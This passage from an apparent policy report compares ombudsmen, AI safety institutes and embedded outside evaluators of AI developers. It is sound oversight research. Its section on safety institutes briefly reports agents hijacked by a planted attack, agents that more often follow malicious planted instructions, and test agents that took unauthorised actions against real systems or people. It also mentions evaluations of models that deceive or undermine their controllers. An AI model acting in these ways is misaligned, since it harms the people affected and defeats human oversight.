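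Korea did pass a law, but it changed what it borrowed. CEPA notes that Korea kept the EU's language of risk and transparency but dropped the heavy inspections before release. Korea also followed the EU in using computing power to identify the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, which brings it under the strictest rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Korea requires 10²⁶, and the model must also be state of the art and pose a serious risk. Berkowitz and colleagues might call Korea's law a receptive transplant, although officials have had less than a year to apply it.

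The best evidence that the Act has influence abroad concerns companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the Act in public statements on AI governance, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. American companies were the largest national group among them. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have also voluntarily followed parts of the EU's code of practice.

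The 47% represents roughly 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample. Only 13% of the companies sampled had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, referred to the Act. Hajdari says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but also explains that it applies to foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be preparing to follow a law that applies to them.

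Citing the Act is also much easier than complying with it. Only 12.4% of all the companies in the analysis had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. When companies change a product for Europe and sell the same version elsewhere, people in other countries benefit without their governments doing anything. But if the software unfairly rejects a job applicant in Nairobi, the applicant cannot ask a European authority to investigate, and Kenya has no AI commissioner.

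## Ombudsmen and complaints about AI

A job applicant wrongly turned down by a county government's software in Kenya could complain for free to the country's ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice. The commission could do very little if the employer were a private company, because its job is to investigate public bodies. Most ombudsmen have this limit, and even a public body can usually refuse to follow their recommendations.

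### From complaint to recommendation

Suppose a council stops a woman's housing benefit because its software flagged her as a likely fraudster. She writes to the ombudsman, which is free and does not require a lawyer. The ombudsman's staff check whether they have authority over the council, whether she has already asked the council to fix the problem, and whether a court is dealing with the case. They turn away many complaints at this stage.

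If the ombudsman accepts her complaint, an investigator asks the council for its files and an explanation, and can usually question the officials involved. *The Ombudsman as an Institution of European Administrative Law* (Haas, 2013) describes the office as having hard powers to investigate and soft powers to decide. An ombudsman can also investigate without a complaint, which helps when software has treated thousands of people badly and few of them know it.

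If the council was at fault, the ombudsman recommends a remedy, perhaps back payment and a review of everyone else the software flagged. Under Romania's statute, as Dragos explains in the *Review of European Administrative Law* (2021), if an authority has done nothing after 30 days, the ombudsman can go to its superior, or to the state's representative in the county if the authority is a local one. The superior or representative then has 45 days to act. The ombudsman can also report unlawful conduct in central government to the cabinet, and must tell parliament if the cabinet has not dealt with it within 20 days. Parliament must discuss and publish the report the ombudsman gives it each year.

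The ombudsman cannot punish anyone. Refusing to comply becomes more embarrassing at each stage, because officials have to justify themselves to their superiors, then to ministers, and finally to members of parliament and journalists. This works only if officials care about their reputation, ministers worry about parliament, and the public trusts the ombudsman.

A government can reject an ombudsman's recommendations when parliament does not force it to act, as a British case shows. In March 2024 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell women that their state pension age was rising. He recommended payments of between £1,000 and £2,950 each and, expecting the department to refuse, asked Parliament to intervene. In December the government, which had a large majority in the House of Commons, apologised for the delay but refused to pay compensation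 that could have cost up to £10.5 billion.

### From Sweden to more than a hundred countries

Sweden created its ombudsman in the constitution of 1809, after a coup had removed the king. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsmen* (2009) says that parliament elected the first one, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, a year later. He was closer to a prosecutor than to a modern ombudsman because he could take officials to court for breaking the law, a power Swedish ombudsmen still have.

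Only Finland copied Sweden's ombudsman office in the next hundred years or so, in its constitution of 1919. Denmark provided for one in 1953, and its first ombudsman, Stephan Hurwitz, took office in 1955. He relied mainly on criticism and recommendations, and he wrote and lectured about his work in English. New Zealand followed in 1962. Most later countries therefore borrowed a model closer to the Danish version than to the Swedish original.

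Countries with very different legal systems then adopted the office. Tanzania created one in 1965 and Guyana in 1966, both soon after independence. Britain's started work in 1967, but people had to send their complaints through a member of Parliament. This reassured members who saw helping constituents as their own job. Portugal and Spain introduced ombudsmen after their dictatorships ended. By 2013, Haas counted ombudsmen in more than 128 countries, including some that had only regional ones.

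Ombudsmen spread because officials in growing welfare states were making many more decisions that could be wrong, and because new democracies wanted to show that they would treat people better. It probably also helped that an ombudsman takes no power away from ministers or judges, though this also makes the office easy to create for show. Dragos classes Romania's ombudsman partly as a transplant meant to give the government legitimacy.

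Germany was less interested in ombudsmen. Haas reports that many German scholars considered them superfluous because courts and parliamentary petition committees already provided "complete" control of the administration. Anyone can petition the federal parliament, whose committee can ask the government for files and urge it to reconsider, and administrative courts examine officials' decisions closely. Germany does have a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, and a few states have general ombudsmen.

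The German objection is fairly strong for someone who has lost a benefit unlawfully, since a court's judgment is worth more than an ombudsman's recommendation. It is weaker for someone dealing with a confusing website or an official who never replies, because bad service is often lawful. Germany's petition committees serve the same function as an ombudsman, although their members are politicians, most of whom usually belong to the governing parties.

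### Romania's People's Advocate

Some Romanian politicians made the same objection in 1990, when a liberal member of the constitutional assembly, Dan Amedeo Lăzărescu, proposed an ombudsman on the Swedish model. They thought the courts could deal with complaints and saw no reason to borrow from a country so different from their own. The assembly reluctantly put the office in the 1991 constitution as the People's Advocate. It did not start work until 1997, and its budget was small.

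For years the People's Advocate achieved little. Ioan Muraru, the ombudsman from 2001 to 2011, complained that public bodies constantly ignored his recommendations and that fewer than half the people who came to him got a solution. Parliament disregarded his special reports. Writing to the ombudsman did not extend the deadline for going to court, so anyone with a serious case was wise to sue instead. Many of those who had heard of the People's Advocate thought the name meant a free lawyer.

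Romania responded by giving the ombudsman access to the courts. From 2003 the ombudsman could challenge a law directly in the Constitutional Court, and from 2004 could sue a public authority in a complainant's name. Muraru had lobbied for the first power but opposed the second, because people already mistook him for a free lawyer and he thought it would make him one. No ombudsman used the power to sue until 2015.

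| Year | Lawsuits against public authorities | Direct challenges to laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 7 |
| 2016 | 2 | 5 |
| 2017 | 4 | 7 |
| 2018 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019 | 6 | 12 |
| 2020, to October | 2 | 11 |

The challenges made the ombudsman well known and drew the office into party politics. Dragos criticises Victor Ciorbea, a former prime minister who held the post from 2015 to 2019, for standing by while the government weakened the law on corruption. Ciorbea's successor, Renate Weber, challenged several government measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Parliament dismissed her in 2021, but the Constitutional Court overturned the dismissal within weeks.

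Dragos calls the transplant "quasi-successful" and wants the ombudsman to go back to mediating between citizens and officials. He makes a good case that the power to challenge laws politicised the job, but his own history of the office shows that hardly anyone listened to the ombudsman before that. The office also continued its ordinary work, and the investigations it opened on its own initiative rose from 198 in 2017 to 1,749 in 2019. Romania's ombudsman fits Teubner's description of a legal irritant well, because the office and the politics around it changed each other.

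### Defenders of the people

Spain's 1978 constitution gave its ombudsman, the *Defensor del Pueblo* (defender of the people), a wider job from the start. The defender protects constitutional rights as well as dealing with bad administration, and can ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a law. In 2019 the court struck down a law on political profiling that allowed parties to collect data on people's political opinions for their election campaigns. It agreed with the defender that the law lacked proper safeguards.

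Guatemala created a human rights ombudsman in its 1985 constitution, and Colombia, Peru and Argentina set up similar offices, called defenders, in the 1990s. Many countries in the region had recently been through military rule or civil war, so human rights abuses were a more pressing concern than administrative delays. In the late 1990s Peru's defender documented cases in which state health workers had sterilised women without proper consent, even though President Alberto Fujimori dominated most other institutions. Argentina's defender can bring court cases, but Congress left the post empty for more than a decade after the holder resigned in 2009.

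In her master's thesis, *The Role of Ombudsperson institution in Eastern and Central European Countries*, Chernobrova (2026) argues that access to a constitutional court is the most important part of an ombudsman's design, because it can turn a finding into a binding result. She also argues that lacking the power to give orders can help an ombudsman when a government is attacking the rule of law, since politicians have less reason to retaliate. Her example is Poland, where the human rights commissioner defended judicial independence in several courts after 2015.

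The two arguments are hard to reconcile. The Polish commissioner was influential largely because he could take part in court cases, and politicians did try to remove him. In 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal, dominated by the governing party's appointees, ruled that he could not stay in office after his term ended, even though parliament had not agreed on a successor. Going to court also helps only if the judges are independent.

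### Compliance rates and their limits

The European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, reports that in 2025 they accepted 89% of the solutions she proposed during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions she made at the end of them. In England, the ombudsman for local government regularly reports that councils carry out more than 99% of its recommendations. Muraru's complaint in Romania counted people who got a solution, not recommendations that officials accepted, so the much worse record it suggests is not directly comparable.

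These figures cannot show which country's ombudsman works best because there is no common international measure of compliance. Some offices count a promise as compliance, while others wait for proof. An ombudsman can also raise its compliance rate by asking for less. Each recommendation usually counts the same, whether it concerns a late letter or compensation for millions of women.

A Dutch case involving automated decisions shows that an ombudsman's good general record can hide serious problems. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for stopping childcare benefits for more than 200 families and recommended compensation, which the families waited over two years to receive. Tens of thousands of other parents turned out to have been treated similarly, and the authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the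 scandal in January 2021.

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated method to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements without calling it unlawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office and withheld legal advice.

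The Netherlands and Australia have different legal traditions, but both have experienced ombudsmen and fairly responsive administrations. The Dutch ombudsman identified an injustice but could not get it corrected quickly, while the Australian ombudsman did not get the information needed to identify the main problem. Getting such information is harder with an AI system, because the officials using it may not understand it themselves.

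### Article 77 of the EU AI Act

Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, data protection authorities and many ombudsmen, extra powers to get information about AI systems. The original version let them request a system's documents without saying that they had to go through another authority. Under an amendment, they now get the documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI products already on sale (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect.

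Suppose an ombudsman for children suspects that a public agency's software is giving disabled children too low a priority for support. The ombudsman asks the surveillance authority for the system's documents, and if the authority does not have them, it must get them from the developer or the agency. If the documents are not enough to establish whether anyone has broken the law on fundamental rights, the ombudsman can make a reasoned request for a technical test of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 77* requires the surveillance authority to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the ombudsman closely.

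Article 77 helps an ombudsman find out what happened but adds no power to order a remedy. It also covers only information that a body needs for its existing job, so an ombudsman who supervises public agencies cannot use it to investigate a private employer's hiring software.

In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (December 2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission criticised the planned change because it feared that surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who delayed or filtered information. It welcomed another part of the amendment, which widened access beyond documents about the Act's listed high-risk uses. The fear seems reasonable, since the final text tells surveillance authorities to act "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. The power to obtain documents may also be of little use until the postponed duties for high-risk systems take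 effect.

Member states had until November 2024 to name their fundamental rights bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, counted 210 of them in 25 countries by May 2025. Italy and Hungary had not named any (Kroet, 2025, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*). Cyprus named its ombudsman, as Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reports, and a list published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, included the Spanish ombudsman, the defender of the people. The EDPS's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the European Ombudsman among the bodies for the EU's own institutions.

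Four of the nine bodies Ireland named to supervise the EU's AI Act are ombudsmen. The Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act* lists the general Ombudsman and the ombudsmen for children, the defence forces, and financial services and pensions.

Ireland's Ombudsman for Children said in April 2026 that it lacked the means to use its new powers properly. Its *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) points out that the outline of the AI bill provided no extra resources for this work. The outline gave Article 77 bodies, such as the Ombudsman, no access to the new AI Office's technical experts or to the forum where regulators would cooperate. It also did not clearly require market surveillance authorities to tell these bodies about serious incidents.

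This request for more money is convincing because an office that normally investigates schools and hospitals would have to read descriptions of training data and judge whether they were adequate. If it could not do this, it would struggle to justify requesting a test. Lending it a few engineers from the AI Office would cost much less than hiring specialists for all nine bodies.

### Complaints written with AI

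The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. Her office believes part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who wanted help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. The office has set up an AI taskforce, recruited an AI officer and taken steps to reduce complaints on subjects it cannot deal with.

New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, reports a growing number of complaints that seem to come from AI. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) says AI can help people who struggle to express their concerns. But AI can also make complaints long and unfocused, and it sometimes cites laws and cases that do not exist.

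For much of the twentieth century, new ombudsmen struggled because few people had heard of their offices. AI tools may partly solve that problem, but they may also bring in more complaints than investigators can handle. An AI ombudsman would probably face this overload early, since the people complaining to it would already use AI.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

A white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, urged regulators to appoint an ombudsman to investigate complaints about AI, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022). In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended one for the United Kingdom, as BusinessCloud reported.

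In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, proposed a federal AI ombudsman in a letter to the minister for digital development. According to the news site www1.ru, the ombudsman would consider complaints from people and organisations about decisions made with AI, analyse errors in algorithms, help settle disputes before they reached court, and advise public bodies on using AI. The listed tasks did not include giving orders to companies or officials.

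An office like that could help correct everyday mistakes, such as a wrongly refused benefit, but it would be much less useful against the government's own surveillance systems. A classical ombudsman's last resort is to embarrass ministers in front of parliament and the press, and Russia's parliament and main media rarely confront the government.

Other current proposals place complaint handling closer to those with the power to act. A bill introduced in New York City in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the city's consumer protection department. The office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The head of the department would appoint the office's director, so the office would be less independent than an ombudsman, but the department could act on its recommendations.

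In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent body that would hear concerns about AI and could punish wrongdoing. Companies would take such a regulator more seriously than an ombudsman, but they might be less open with investigators who could later punish them.

### Private companies and financial ombudsmen

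Many complaints about automated systems concern companies. In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that chatbots and rigid websites were leaving people stuck, and that they often gave up on asserting their rights. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that the services had received over 117,000 questions and complaints the year before. About 71,000 concerned consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy, and 36,000 concerned public services. These totals cover questions and complaints of every kind, so the share involving AI is unknown.

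An ombudsman's criticism worries a company less than it worries a government department, because no minister has to defend the company in parliament and its customers may never hear about the case. Classical ombudsmen therefore tend to approach AI companies indirectly. When Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed an inquiry into the energy use of general-purpose AI models, she addressed her advice to the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The same month, she also approached the Commission about outside experts who use AI to evaluate applications for EU funds (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026).

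Financial ombudsmen deal with companies directly, and many can give orders. They share the name of the classical office but work more like small, informal courts. In Britain, a customer can take a complaint about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and can award more than £400,000. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the bank. Banks also pay a fee for most cases, even those they win, which gives them a reason to settle early.

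Countries use different legal means to make decisions on financial complaints binding. Ireland's financial ombudsman can order compensation of up to €500,000, subject to an appeal to the High Court. Despite German doubts about public ombudsmen, insurers there set up a private one in 2001 and agreed to obey its decisions on claims of up to €10,000. A 2018 law allows Russia's financial ombudsman to issue decisions that bind banks and insurers. Australia's constitution reserves federal judicial power for courts, so financial firms there must join a complaints scheme and agree by contract to accept its decisions.

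These schemes already cover some uses of AI. If an Irish bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the financial ombudsman can investigate the bank. As an Article 77 body, the ombudsman can also ask for the system's documents. Financial ombudsmen are usually reluctant to tell a bank whom to lend to, but they can decide whether it treated the customer fairly.

Companies that develop AI models are harder to include in an ombudsman scheme than banks. A bank needs a licence and has a contract with the person complaining, whose loss can usually be measured in money. An AI developer often needs no licence, and the victim of a deepfake may never have been its customer. Binding awards would also do little about a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, so dealing with such models is a job for a regulator.

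Paying users of chatbots and AI agents are a more promising group, and Australia offers a precedent in telecoms. Internet providers there must join the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which dates from 1993, even though most of them need no individual licence. The ombudsman's decisions can bind them up to a financial limit. A legislature could require AI companies with paying customers to join a similar scheme. This would work best in a large market, because a foreign developer with few subscribers in a country like Kenya might stop selling there instead of joining.

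## AI safety institutes and outside evaluators

Before deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, a regulator has to know what the model can do. An evaluator might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or check whether a beginner learns more about making a pathogen from the model than from an internet search. If the results are alarming, somebody has to delay the release, demand better safeguards or punish the developer for ignoring the problem.

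Acting on a safety test's result depends much more on local law than running the test does. A model's weights are the same in London and Seoul, so two teams that run the same test should get similar results under any legal tradition. Language probably affects the results more than legal tradition does. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Withdrawing a model from sale, by contrast, requires a statute, an official willing to use it and a court that will uphold the decision. But law can affect testing too, because evaluators need access to the model and a reason to report honestly.

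### How five institutes get access to models

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests some of the most capable models before release, but only if their developers agree. Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and that companies choose which models to submit. The institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds and publishes some of its results.

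The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI had worked with both the American and British institutes and gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

Developers sometimes act on such findings quickly. In 2025 the American institute found an attack that took over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. It had good reason to, because the flaw threatened its customers and was easy to repair. A finding that required months of delay would test voluntary cooperation more.

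Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without permission. In 2025 the American institute tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on one of them were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Because a government body was comparing a foreign competitor's products with American ones, results from a second institute would have been useful.

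Japan's institute, which opened in 2024 inside a government technology agency, has focused on testing guides. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in 2025. The government also has some influence over models as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline described by Schwab and colleagues, companies that sell generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements, and officials check the system before release and after a major update. The guideline does not bind companies that sell only to the public.

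Korea put its institute in a state research centre in 2024. The Framework Act requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves and send the results to the science ministry, which can order them to correct violations. The institute can advise the ministry but cannot issue such orders. In Singapore the institute is part of a university, and the government publishes voluntary testing tools for companies. It has promised to test frontier models itself, but Schwab and colleagues found no requirement for developers to take part.

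Testing can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A country that copies the British institute therefore needs secure computers and experienced staff as well as a friendly relationship with developers.

### Testing rules in twenty jurisdictions

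Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer found 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, only six of them in binding law. Four of the six require a test or audit, and only two of those four apply to the company that built the model. One of the two is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them by trying to make them misbehave.

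The other is Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act, which asks companies only to try to get high-impact AI certified in advance. That weak wording may be why the paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, even though the main text counts Korea's as one.

Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves, while 30 allow an independent third party to do it. Most specify a type of test but not what would count as failing it. Only two cover tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the main question about biological weapons. A company could comply with many of these provisions by giving its own model an easy test.

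Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU. Only the EU's body, the AI Office, has enforcement powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. Even the EU does not require developers to hire outside testers.

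A good reason to keep testers and enforcers apart is that companies may be more open with people who cannot punish them. In US aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, but the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, must reply formally within 90 days. A legislature could give an AI safety institute the same right to a reply without making it a regulator.

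An institute's findings help only if some authority receives them and can use them. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. In most of these countries, an institute could discover a serious danger and have nobody to report it to except the developer.

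### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026 private evaluators gained some of the closest access to AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

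Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

The most detailed account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic is in Japanese. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists customer data, confidential legal advice and the internal design of the models among the things the METR team normally cannot see. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators also work with its competitors, so the team must keep its work separate from the rest of METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. At the lowest of the three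 access levels, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything.

METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration.

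Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, as the terms allowed, and METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the full report. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, so members of Parliament, like everyone else, have to take METR's word for much of it.

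An earlier review had gone more smoothly under worse terms. It covered Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might act against people's wishes, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions. It could easily have wanted some, since according to 春夏冬 the METR reviewers agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Hanretty and Koop found a similar gap between formal and actual independence among regulators. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the November one contained far more commercial secrets.

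### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

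Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approved the people involved and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction could keep a great deal from the public, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

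The OpenAI arrangement has one advantage over Anthropic's published terms. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a model's release. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own corporate structure.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people who control them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may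 report the refusal.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that employees outside a pre-approved list cannot have substantive conversations with Apollo unless OpenAI is told. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

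Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. He is pleased that OpenAI is doing any of this voluntarily but says it falls short of what Altman promised, and both judgments seem fair.

### What bank examiners can do

American law gives bank examiners powers that neither company has given its evaluators:

| | American bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
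|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary six-week agreement |
| Who limits what they see | The bank cannot refuse its records | Anthropic, in a few categories | OpenAI |
| Who can cut the findings | Not the bank | Anthropic, in preset categories | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| Publication | Reports are normally confidential | Allowed without approval | Allowed, except for internal-only models |
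| Power to order changes | Their agency has it | None | None |

A bank cannot dismiss examiners because it dislikes their conclusions, and it commits a crime if it deliberately obstructs an examination. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers and order it to stop. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

AI developers have far more control over how these arrangements end. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, after their pilot, but have not settled the details. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has at the company. Gyges also points out that METR works from a building that houses some AI company staff, and that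 some METR staff have close social ties to people at the companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR can be a meaningful check, contrary to Gyges's conclusion, although Gyges is right that it lacks legal authority. Bank examiners rarely publish anything about a particular bank, while METR's November report led a parliamentary committee to question Anthropic and, according to NPR, added to calls for new regulation. METR relies on publicity instead of legal power, and publicity, like an ombudsman's criticism, works only if someone with power is paying attention.

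Bank supervisors have also acted too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had measured many of the problems and had the legal power to force the bank to fix them.

An examiner's employer can also affect the results. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Both used the same rating system, but federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often. One likely reason is that state officials worried more about the local economy. A government hoping to attract AI companies might put similar pressure on its institute.

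### The same audit firms under different laws

Company auditing is a good test of whether measurement depends on local law, because the same few firms work all over the world. *The Joint Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits on Earnings Quality around the World* (2008), by Jere Francis and Dechun Wang, compares clients of the largest international audit firms with clients of other auditors, using company accounts from 42 countries between 1994 and 2004.

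Francis and Wang looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts because they could not observe the audits themselves. A manager can hide a bad year by adjusting estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, so unusually large adjustments are suspicious. A reluctance to report losses is also suspicious. They then checked whether these signs varied with how strongly each country's law protected investors.

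Accounts were more reliable where investor protection was stronger among clients of the big firms, but investor protection made no clear difference among clients of other auditors. The big firms used the same names and similar methods everywhere, so their methods alone did not guarantee the same quality of work. Francis and Wang's explanation is that a famous firm has more to lose from a failed audit, but only where investors or officials are likely to penalize it.

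The evidence has weaknesses. Companies choose their auditors, and honest companies in well-regulated countries may prefer the big firms. A global firm's local offices are often separate partnerships with their own staff. Investor protection scores can contain mistakes, as Spamann showed by correcting one of the best-known indices.

For AI, the study suggests that a government shouldn't assume that inviting METR is enough to get its usual standard of work. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability currently risks little beyond its reputation. Lawmakers could make evaluators liable for careless work, but a heavy penalty might lead them to stop doing evaluations, and there are few good evaluators.

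### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives without changing the law. Factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation might lose a customer.

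Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years, and chose about half of the factories at random for a new system. Under that system:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
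- other engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards to check them
- in the second year, auditors could earn more for accurate reports

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

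Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. They had the same training, equipment and legal duties under both, so neither incompetence nor a general culture of dishonesty could explain the difference. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely.

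The trial tested the changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. But they give a strong reason to be wary when AI companies choose their own evaluators. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation, which is close to the old system in Gujarat. METR and Transluce take no payment for their embedded work apart from free computing, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. They still need the company's goodwill to be invited back, and an evaluator whose importance comes from its access risks losing that access by being too critical.

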